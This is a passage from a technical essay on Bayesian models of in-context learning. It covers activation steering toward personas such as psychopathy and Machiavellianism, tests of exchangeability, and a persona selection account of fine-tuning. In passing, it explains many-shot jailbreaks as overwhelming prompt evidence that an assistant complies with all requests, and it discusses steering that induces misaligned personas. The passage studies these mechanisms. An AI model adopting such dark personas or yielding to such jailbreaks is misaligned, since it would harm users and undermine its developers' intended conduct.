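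$$n^*=\left[\frac{-(a\,m+b)}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $am+b$ is positive, the persona is already the more likely of the two with no examples, so there is no crossover.

Suppose the stamp collector has $b=-6$, a probability of about 0.25%, with $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the crossover comes at $(6/1.5)^2=16$ examples. Steering with $am=3$ lowers it to $(3/1.5)^2=4$ examples, and steering with $am=-3$ raises it to $(9/1.5)^2=36$.

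| Examples | Steering away ($am=-3$) | No steering | Steering towards ($am=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% |

The effect of the same amount of steering depends on how many examples the prompt contains. Steering towards the persona raises its probability by less than five percentage points with no examples, by 64 points after nine, and by about four after 36. Someone who tested the vector only on an empty prompt would conclude that it was weak.

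Because of the discount, the same amount of steering also matches the effect of more examples when the prompt is longer. Steering with $am=3$ has the same effect as adding 4 examples to a prompt that has none, or 20 examples to a prompt that already has 16.

The discount also makes the effect of new examples depend on how many the prompt already contains. The collector reaches 4.7% either after four examples without steering or with steering and no examples. Under Bayes' rule with two hypotheses and independent examples, the same new evidence should shift both cases equally, because they start from the same log-odds. Under this formula, four more examples raise the first case to 15% and the second to 50%, because examples early in a prompt count for more.

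### The experiment

The main tests used five questionnaires of 1,000 yes-or-no items each. Three cover the dark traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model's output.

They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. For each combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples, each with a random final question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They fitted the formula's four free parameters for each pairing of a persona with a language model, using the 725 averages from 29 of the steering strengths.

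To test the formula, they divided the 29 steering strengths into ten groups of two or three neighbouring values. They then predicted the results for each group using parameters fitted on the other nine. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and the measured averages, and between the predicted and measured crossover points.

| Setting | Correlation, all averages | Correlation, crossover points |
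|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.98 | – |
| Four personas with higher priors, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | – |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | – |

Llama 70B needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, often far fewer than the smaller models did. In the sentiment task, which involves no persona, the model has to label sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative under a scheme that rotates the labels. It needed substantially more examples for this than in the persona tests. The formula fits this task well, which suggests that it describes learning from examples in general, including learning a persona.

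### What the held-out forecasts test

To predict behaviour at a steering strength of 0.5, the formula uses parameters fitted to the same persona in the same language model, at strengths just above and below 0.5 and at all 25 prompt lengths. The forecast is an interpolation, except for the groups at the two ends of the range, which require a short extrapolation. None of the folds tests a new persona, a new language model, or prompts longer than those in the fit, so the results cannot be used to predict $b$ or $\gamma$ for an unmeasured persona.

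Correlation can also be high for a poor forecast of an S-shaped curve, because much of the data lies on the flat parts near 0 and 1. Suppose the collector's true crossover is 16 examples and a forecast with $\gamma=1.2$ instead of 1.5 puts it at 25. Over the 25 prompt lengths in the experiment, the forecast and the truth still correlate at 0.96, although the forecast is 32 percentage points too low at 24 examples. The correlations for the crossover points tell us more about the steep part of the curve, but forecasts that were always 50% too high would also correlate perfectly with the true crossovers.

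The same data allow a stricter test. The parameter $b$ is the log-odds of the persona's answer with no examples and no steering. Measurements with steering alone determine $a$, and measurements with examples alone determine $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. These measurements make up 53 of the 725 averages. The formula would then have to predict, without further fitting, the other 672, where both interventions act at once. If the effects of steering and examples do not add on the log-odds scale, those predictions would be wrong.

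### The same formula without Bayes

Once $\alpha$ is fixed, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression with two predictors, $m$ and $n^{1-\alpha}$. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for logistic regression. As with the simpler S-curve in $n$ alone, a close fit therefore cannot favour the Bayesian reading over the regression. A more informative test would compare the formula with curves of a different shape, such as one with an extra term for the product of $m$ and $n^{1-\alpha}$, but the reported scores only measure how well the formula fits the data.

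Researchers already measure one of the coefficients, $a$, though they don't describe it in terms of priors. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a definition of steerability from earlier work, the slope of the best-fit straight line when the average logit difference between two completions is plotted against steering strength. This slope is $a$ because the logit difference between two completions equals the log-odds of one against the other.

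In the regression, the log-odds scale is a convention and the absence of a product term is a choice, but both follow from Bayes' rule if steering changes the prior. The Bayesian reading also predicts the results of experiments that the regression does not cover. Examples that contradict the persona should cancel examples that support it. More revealing examples should raise $\gamma$ without changing $a$ or $b$, and a new steering vector should change only $a$.

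Steering and examples both had less effect on narcissism than on the other traits, which does not fit easily with this division between prior and evidence. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a weaker signal in the likelihood may explain both results. But in their model steering acts on the prior, so a weak likelihood should not reduce its effect. A better explanation might be that the activations for a narcissist's answers differ little from those for other answers, which would make both $a$ and $\gamma$ small.

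The paper also tests steering vectors built from prompts that already contained several examples. After rescaling to equal length, these vectors worked less well than one built from a single question, a result the paper calls counter-intuitive. If examples and steering moved the activations along a single line from the neutral persona to the target, the vector's direction should not depend so much on the number of examples in the prompt.

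### Does a steering vector behave like a prior?

A prior shifts the log-odds by the same amount however much evidence follows. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses, where the hidden variable is the coin's bias, not a character. They gave language models a record of tosses followed by new tosses, and measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next toss. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations for records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads.

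Li and colleagues first applied the vector at every position, as in the persona experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift in log-odds stayed constant as new tosses accumulated, as the formula predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of new tosses, so the formula would need the extra product term. In Qwen3-8B, the vector did not change the prediction until new tosses arrived. It then moved the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3, and the model's response to sixteen new tosses fell to about a seventh of its usual size. Li and colleagues measured that response in probability, so a constant shift in log-odds towards the flat end of the curve, where probability changes little, would explain some of the fall. The additive formula therefore held in only one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, which Bigelow and colleagues used for most of their work.

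Li and colleagues also added the vector only once, at the last few tokens of the record. In the two 8B models, the prediction changed as intended, but sixteen new tosses then erased most of the change. At most 12% of it survived in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for a difference that came from real tosses. A passage of the same length about a town library did not erase it, so the loss came from the new evidence rather than the extra distance. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change survived at least as well as a difference from real tosses.

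Their explanation is that these networks keep no running count of evidence and instead re-estimate the coin's bias from the text each time. Adding a vector once therefore has no lasting effect, because it leaves no trace in the text. On this account, "change of prior" describes steering in the smaller models only while the vector is being added, since a real prior would persist without being reapplied.

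A constant shift should also be the same under different characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) took one vector, derived from the Assistant's preferences between tasks, and applied it while the model played each of six personas. Pushing the vector towards one task and away from another raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95% on average, and every persona responded strongly. When the model wrote freely, the same vector could amplify the active persona, and it seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. The vector represents preferences rather than a character, so this is not a direct test of the formula, but it does show that a shift that looks uniform in forced choices can have different effects on different personas in free text.

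### More than two personas

The formula compares one persona with a single alternative that blends everything else. For the stamp collector, that alternative is "not a stamp collector", which includes some people, such as coin collectors, who would give many of the same answers.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* repeated the question-and-answer test with five personas, including agreeableness and an interest in science. It expressed the model's activations after each prompt as a weighted combination of five persona vectors, with weights summing to one. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the weight on the demonstrated persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 as examples were added, and it correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the persona's answer. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the weight rose from 0.20 to 0.59 and the correlation was 0.97. These results link the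 activations to the behaviour that Bigelow and colleagues measured, but the evidence is only correlational. The paper leaves steering along these persona vectors to future work.

It also mixed statements from two personas, psychopathy and an interest in science, in prompts of 32 statements. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements, with a correlation of 0.985. A posterior over two distinct characters would be expected to change more sharply. With 24 statements from the scientist and 8 from the other persona, equal priors, and the parameters of the stamp collector, the net evidence is $1.5\times\sqrt{32}\times\frac{24-8}{32}=4.2$ nats. The scientist's probability should then be 98.6%, whereas a straight line gives about 75%. A straight line fits a speaker who has traits in degrees, or a network that averages the statements. However, the correlation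 alone does not show whether the change was gradual, since a weight that switched abruptly at equal shares would still have a correlation of 0.96 over the seven shares tested.

### Where the fit breaks down

Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, which can hide how steering affects each prompt. Suppose half of the prompts have log-odds of 3 and half have −3, so the average probability is 50%. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds of every prompt, the average probability rises to 75%. That corresponds to log-odds of only 1.1, so a fit to the average would underestimate the effect on each prompt by almost two thirds. Steering may also shift some prompts in the opposite direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs failed, weakened or reversed on others.

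The formula fails under strong steering. It predicts near-certainty at large $m$, but in Llama 3.1 8B the effect followed the S-curve only up to a strength of about 3 for the dark traits and 1.5 for the other two personas. Beyond a threshold that differed between personas, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back towards 50%, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues limit the formula to the range in which more steering always moves the answer the same way. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) defends this kind of restriction, arguing that linearity can be a useful basis for steering even if it holds only approximately or locally. Users still have to find the edge of the range by experiment, because none of the formula's four parameters specifies it.

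Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the concept non-linearly, that their method may build poor vectors for this model, or that the model may hardly represent the concept at all. The formula can fit this result if $a$ is set to zero, but it does not predict which models will behave this way.

The yes-or-no format limits what these fits can establish about characters. A language model that answers "Yes" to "I could happily spend a weekend sorting stamps" may have taken on the collector's whole outlook, or it may only have learned which statements to endorse. Both cases would produce the same curve against $m$ and $n$. Asking the steered model to plan a holiday and counting how often the plan includes a stamp fair would distinguish them.

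## Tests of whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

The formula for steering and examples was fitted to averages over many random prompts, and a logistic regression would fit those averages equally well. Bayes' rule also constrains how a model's predictions on different prompts relate to one another, which allows a more direct test. Some of these constraints hold for every prior, so researchers can check them without knowing the model's.

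### Order and imagined data

The persona models treat the examples in a prompt as independent draws from one hidden source $\theta$. The probability of a whole sequence is then

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i\mid\theta)\;\pi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so every reordering of the examples has the same probability. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

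A learner that follows the rule of succession gives heads on the next flip a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). It gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of $\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac14=\frac1{12}$, and tails, heads, heads a probability of $\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac12=\frac1{12}$. Its predictions are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the flips doesn't affect a sequence's probability. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any learner with exchangeable predictions behaves like a Bayesian with some prior over some hidden variable.

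Exchangeability implies a second constraint, the martingale property. Given the same data, the learner must make the same prediction for the next example as for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k.$$

After three heads and one tail, the learner above gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it samples the fifth flip from its own prediction, it draws heads with probability 2/3 and moves to 5/7, or draws tails with probability 1/3 and moves to 4/7. The average is $\frac23\times\frac57+\frac13\times\frac47=\frac23$, the same as before the flip. A learner that moved to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails would average about 0.73, so its own samples would make it more confident in heads on average.

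### Models that listen to themselves

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. For the coin task, they gave a model 20, 50 or 100 tosses, told it the tosses were independent with a fixed but unknown bias, and had it continue the sequence 200 times. Their main statistic is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. They compared it with the range an ordinary Bayesian learner would produce by chance.

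When the continuation was half as long as the data, most models stayed within that range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When it was twice as long, more models fell outside the range. In a further run without the GPT models, the remaining models continued 100 tosses with 1,000 more, and the sampled tosses drifted steadily towards 1. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucinations", because the model changes its prediction by querying itself.

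A pass or fail result gives little indication of how large a violation is. By a rough calculation for a fair coin, chance alone can account for a difference between the halves of up to about 2.8 percentage points in continuations of 25 tosses and 1.4 points in continuations of 100. The test can therefore miss a small drift in short continuations, and some of the extra failures on longer ones may occur because the test is more sensitive there. Errors also accumulate. Falck and colleagues note that a model with a small chance of departing from the task at each step will probably do so at some point in a long continuation. With a 1% chance per step, the probability of at least one departure is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100.

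The models did worse on the other two tasks. In one, the model continued a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance of 1. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5's samples had a variance of 0.71, whereas a Bayesian who knows that the noise has variance 1 must produce samples with a variance of at least 1, since uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. In the third task, the model read invented patient records of fever and a disease and predicted further diagnoses. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

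Falck and colleagues also measured how fast uncertainty shrinks with more data, using how widely the share of ones varied between continuations. For an ordinary Bayesian learner, this spread falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as much data halves it. GPT-3 170B and Mistral 7B came close to this rate, but the spread fell more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. A strong prior near the true bias could explain that overconfidence, but it would also keep the spread narrow with more data, whereas GPT-3.5's spread was too wide by then.

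The scaling law of Arora and colleagues cannot account for a spread that falls at a slower rate. Its efficiency coefficient multiplies the evidence from every example by a constant, which changes the size of the spread but not the rate at which it falls. The rate would be slower if evidence grew as $n^{1-\delta}$, as in the steering formula. With $\delta=0.5$, four times as much data would narrow the posterior by a factor of only 1.4.

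### A discount for old evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Adding a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time" barely changed the predictions of models without instruction tuning, which mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever the sentence specified. Adding example flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, although even 100 did not bring Llama 3.1 8B all the way to the correct distribution. In the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were no better at this.

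To see how single flips change the prediction, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin's probability of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway. They described the model by two running counts, $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, with a predicted probability of heads of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Before each new flip, both counts shrink by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad\beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}].$$

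Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller $\gamma$, the counts never add up to much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips, however long the sequence is. The last column below gives this limit.

| Model | Best-fit $\gamma$ | Flips' worth of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
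| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most deviations come from poor priors. The fitted values don't support the second conclusion very well. If a learner remembers only two flips, the problem is in its updates, and no choice of prior would fix it. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, this learner's estimate would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.24, which may partly explain why 100 flips were not enough. But the coin in this experiment did change, and a Bayesian who thinks that coins can change should also discount old flips. A $\gamma$ below 1 is therefore an error only if the model has reason to treat the coin as fixed.

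Gupta and colleagues also report that instruction tuning generally lowers $\gamma$, as it did for Llama and Gemma, though it raised $\gamma$ for Mistral. In the tests by Falck and colleagues, the two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst.

The two papers look contradictory, but one learner could produce both sets of results. The discounted counts satisfy the martingale property, because if $p=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, the expected prediction after one invented flip is

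$$\frac{\gamma\alpha+p}{\gamma(\alpha+\beta)+1}=\frac{p\,\big[\gamma(\alpha+\beta)+1\big]}{\gamma(\alpha+\beta)+1}=p.$$

Predictions that give recent coin flips more weight than earlier ones are not exchangeable. A model that forgets earlier examples in this way would pass a test of the martingale property, which checks only average drift, even though its predictions depend strongly on the order of the examples.

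### Gambler's fallacy and sudden switches

The opposite error, expecting a streak to end, also occurs. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked OpenAI's models of the time to simulate a coin with a stated probability of tails. Since the prompt fixes the bias, earlier flips should have no effect on later ones. GPT-3.5 instead followed a learned idea of what random sequences look like. It avoided long runs, as people do when they try to write down random flips, and the share of tails varied less across its sequences than across sequences from a real coin. A rule that pushes the average of the last five flips back towards the stated probability described its sequences better than a model of independent flips did. For a fair coin, this rule gives tails a probability of 80% after four heads and one tail.

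Bigelow and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 repeating patterns, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process had produced them. Up to some length, the model was confident that the sequence was random, and then it quickly became confident that it was not. They interpret this as model selection, in which the network uses only the most probable hypothesis, rather than model averaging, which the mixture formula describes.

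A sudden switch is weak evidence for selection, since averaging also gives a steep S-shaped curve. Each coin flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of that pattern against a fair coin, so the pattern's probability rises from 5% to 95% within about nine flips. The width of the transition would distinguish the two accounts, since selection should complete it in a single flip.

If a persona has a posterior probability of 30% and another is more probable, a model that averages over personas should act like the first in about 30% of its samples, while a model that selects the most probable persona should almost never do so.

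### Training a model to update

Some deviations from Bayes' rule may come from training that never rewarded careful updating. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using models from earlier work on flight recommendations. A user has fixed, hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. An exact Bayesian assistant exists for this task.

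The study compared two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B. One had learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The other had learned to give the flight the user chose, which is the usual kind of training label.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant (chance is 33%) | 84% | 69% |
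| Agreement after injecting a new belief about the user | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement when exact arithmetic replaces the model's own last step | 86% | 78% |

For the second row, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of the model's activations with values typical of a different preference, then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The copy trained on true choices scored about 50%, which is chance on this measure, so it hardly used the injected belief. For the third row, they used a linear probe to read the model's beliefs from its activations and calculated the best flight from those beliefs. This raised the score of the copy trained on the Bayesian assistant by only two points, so its remaining errors come mostly from its beliefs and not from how it acts on them.

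Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change the accuracy of either copy, as exchangeability requires. The unmodified Gemma model performed near chance, so its order-invariance is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. Tsvilodub and colleagues also restricted which tokens the Bayesian copy could attend to. Agreement fell to 56% when it had to update round by round, and to 68% when it could gather all the evidence at once. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that networks keep no running count of evidence.

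These results show that fine-tuning can install fairly coherent updating on one narrow task. They don't show that ordinary post-training does so.

### Which prior does a network learn?

The tests so far measure whether a model updates correctly on some prior. Experiments with small networks test which prior it learns, which may differ from the one in its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector $\mathbf w$ of eight numbers, and the network sees up to 16 noisy examples $y=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+\text{noise}$. They drew $M$ vectors from a normal distribution and trained only on those.

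The predictor with the lowest training loss assigns all its prior probability to those $M$ vectors, so it resembles a model with a fixed list of personas. Ridge regression instead uses the normal distribution as its prior over $\mathbf w$, so it also handles new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the predictor with the fixed list and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, even though this raised its training loss. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). More training data per task pulled the network towards the fixed-list predictor below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the threshold, and larger networks had a higher one.

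They called the general solution non-Bayesian because it does not use the training distribution as its prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes the label. On its account, the learner weighs the two predictors against each other during training, and each of them is itself Bayesian. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and on how complicated it is. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds of the memorizing predictor $M$ against the generalizing predictor $G$ are

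$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the average loss of $G$ minus that of $M$ on the training tasks, so the first term is evidence for memorizing. The exponent $1-\alpha$ is the same discount as in the steering formula. The second term is the prior. It depends on the difference in complexity between the two predictors, each raised to the power $\beta$ first, and the paper estimates complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A list of tasks gets longer with every task, while the rule for the general solution stays the same length. The network's prediction is

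$$\sigma(\eta)\,M+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G .$$

The formula accounts for the shift from generalizing to memorizing that Aswadi and colleagues also observed. At small $N$ the simpler solution wins, and as evidence accumulates the better-fitting one overtakes it. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before the switch, and halving the loss advantage would quadruple it again. Adding tasks increases the complexity term. It also reduces the loss advantage, because predictions based on a long enough list of tasks are almost the same as predictions based on the whole range. The switch can then take longer than any practical training run.

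The paper fitted three parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, across 11 training runs in each of three settings: regression, classification, and drawing balls from urns. Over many variations of network and task size, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' outputs, agreed with the classifiers 92% of the time, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn networks' outputs. Part of this success is easy to achieve, because one of the two predictors alone describes the network well for most combinations of $N$ and $D$. Locating the boundary between the two predictors is a harder test, and the predicted switching times matched the measured ones except that the last two switches came later than predicted.

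With very diverse training, Raventós and colleagues found that the network only gets closer to the general solution, whereas the urn networks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* kept moving slowly towards memorizing. Both predictors must also be known in advance, and they do not always just compete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), strategies helped each other to develop, and networks eventually settled on a hybrid strategy.

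For personas, the memorizing predictor corresponds to a list of the authors in the training data, and the general predictor corresponds to a prior over possible authors, which allows new combinations of traits that are not on the list. Nobody knows how many distinct authors web text effectively contains or how complex each one is for a network to store, so $\eta$ cannot be calculated for a real model. A model could also plausibly combine the two, storing a few famous characters individually and covering everyone else with a general rule.

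### What persona models need from the updating

The general result by Wolf and colleagues, that every sufficiently distinct component has some prompt that brings it out, holds despite all of these failures. It follows from splitting the model's own probability distribution into two parts, so it does not assume that examples are independent or that their order is irrelevant. The S-shaped curve in the number of shots is also fairly robust, because persona experiments usually average over random selections of examples, so differences due to order mostly cancel out.

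Predictions about individual prompts are easier to refute. For a prompt with four statements from a psychopath followed by four from a scientist, the simplest persona models predict that reversing the order changes nothing. If Llama 3.1 8B discounted earlier evidence about personas at the rate it discounts earlier coin flips, the last four statements would carry 62% of the weight. In its Instruct version, they would carry 96%.

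However, a discount measured on coin flips may not apply to personas. After 50 matching examples, the rule of succession leaves an error of 1.9%. The same rule with Llama's $\gamma$ of 0.88 leaves 0.02%, because the discount also shrinks the prior counts, which makes the error fall exponentially. The many-shot measurements by Anil and colleagues followed a power law instead. So either models discount earlier examples less in those prompts, or running counts describe their behavior there poorly.

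The martingale property matters most when a model reads a lot of its own text. Suppose a model begins 5% of its stories with a hostile narrator, and hostile narrators make hostile remarks at a constant rate. A coherent model will become more certain about the narrator within each story, but across many stories the rate of hostile remarks should be the same on page ten as on page one. If the rate rises, the mix of characters has changed as the text got longer, without any new outside evidence. The upward drift in long coin sequences is some reason to check for this, which requires only samples from the model.

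Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer current. Falck and colleagues tested models from 2020 to 2023, and OpenAI has withdrawn the main GPT-3.5 model that Bigelow and colleagues studied. Gupta and colleagues' method requires token probabilities, which makers of closed models often withhold. Their coin experiments and the flight experiments used open models of at most 12 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Some recent work moves the coin task into conversations. In one format of *BayesBench* (2026), the user reports one flip per message and also gives the totals of heads and tails in the last message. If the flips are exchangeable, those totals contain all the relevant evidence, so a model could answer correctly from the last message without tracking the earlier flips.

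None of these studies applied the order test or the martingale test to personas. The flight task comes closest because its hidden variable is a person's preferences, but that person is the user, not a character the model plays. The yes-or-no questionnaires from the steering experiments would be enough for an order test. Researchers could take one set of 32 answers, half from each of two personas, present it in 100 different orders, and compare the spread of the predictions with the effect of replacing a few answers.

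## Fine-tuning as an update over characters

The tests of exchangeability and the martingale property concern text in a prompt, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. Marks and colleagues make a parallel claim about training. In their persona selection model, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and fine-tuning changes the weights so that the characters who would have written that example become more probable.

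### What the persona selection model states

The model has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas. It includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates this distribution. Training on an input $x$ with output $y$ raises the hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$, and lowers those that predict the opposite.
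3. The result is still a distribution over Assistants, so chance and the current conversation affect which one appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. To predict that behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues state the update in words. As a formula, it is Bayes' rule with the training pair as evidence:

$$p(c\mid x,y)=\frac{p(c)\,p(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{j}p(j)\,p(y\mid x,j)}.$$

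The update only conditions on the input, because a developer chose it. A character gains probability if it makes the output relatively likely given that input. The same output can therefore be strong evidence of malice after one input and no evidence after another.

They also list claims that the model does not make:

- Understanding the Assistant need not explain everything the system does.
- Post-training can teach new capabilities. No persona in the pretraining data knew the syntax with which Claude calls external tools, and Marks and colleagues describe this as the network learning that the Assistant knows it.
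- The Assistant need not be one coherent character in every context. They explain many-shot jailbreaks as overwhelming evidence, supplied by the prompt, that the Assistant complies with all requests.
- The network can fall out of character. For example, some models that have to repeat one word many times drift into text that resembles their pretraining data.
- The network can portray the Assistant badly. Marks and colleagues blame miscounted letters in "strawberry" on the network's limits, not on the Assistant's personality.

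Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they leave few observations that would count against the model.

Marks and colleagues consider a stricter view, that a fine-tuned model is still a pure text predictor with revised probabilities for the hidden context, and find it somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and broke off just before the result. In 88% of cases, Claude continued the message with the result that led to the task it usually prefers, and in 1% with the other result. Over many variants of the experiment, the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%. The coin toss is part of the user's text, so a better estimate of the Assistant's character should not affect the predicted result.

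### One training step compared with Bayes' rule

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, in the direction that lowers the loss. It doesn't explicitly compute a posterior, so it may or may not carry out the update that the persona selection model describes. The simplest case to check is a mixture of fixed characters, where training adjusts only the mixture weights $w_c$, the characters' probabilities.

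Take three kinds of programmer who might be behind an assistant's replies. Malicious programmers have a prior of 0.001, careless ones 0.2 and careful ones 0.799. In reply to an ordinary request, they produce a certain kind of insecure code with probabilities $p_c$ of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.001. All these numbers are illustrative. The posterior after one such reply is

$$r_c=\frac{w_c\,p_c}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j},$$

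which is 2.2% for malice.

Expectation-maximization, the standard method for fitting mixtures, computes the posterior of every component for every example, then sets each component's weight to its average posterior across the examples. With a single example, the average is the posterior itself, so one round updates the weights exactly as Bayes' rule does.

On a batch of five insecure replies, expectation-maximization averages five posteriors of 2.2% and gets 2.2%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 90%. The results differ because expectation-maximization allows a different author for each reply, while the Bayesian update over personas assumes that one author wrote them all.

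For gradient descent, write the mixture weights in terms of logits, $w_c=e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, as networks usually represent probabilities. The derivative of the example's log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_c}\log\sum_j w_j p_j=\frac{w_c\,p_c-w_c\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_j w_j p_j}=r_c-w_c .$$

One step therefore moves each logit by the learning rate times (posterior − prior). The logit rises exactly when the character's posterior exceeds its prior, as Bayes' rule requires, but the step is the wrong size. Bayes' rule adds $\log p_c$ to each logit however rare the character is, whereas the gradient for a rare character is tiny because its posterior and prior are both tiny. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 1.

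| Programmer | Prior | Posterior under Bayes' rule | Change in logit | Probability after the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.10% | 2.2% | +0.02 | 0.13% |
| Careless | 20.0% | 95.9% | +0.76 | 53.8% |
| Careful | 79.9% | 1.9% | −0.78 | 46.1% |

Bayes' rule raises the odds of malice against carelessness from 1 in 200 to 1 in 44, whereas the gradient step lowers them to 1 in 419. Gradient descent initially favours the careless programmer because he is common and explains the code fairly well.

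If training continues on the same kind of example, malice eventually becomes the leading hypothesis because it gives the code the highest probability. In an approximate solution of the equations, the probability of malice falls to about 0.016% before recovering, and malice takes the lead after around 2,000 steps, compared with four examples under Bayes' rule. If malicious programmers were ten times rarer, Bayes' rule would require one or two more examples, while gradient descent would require about a hundred times as many steps.

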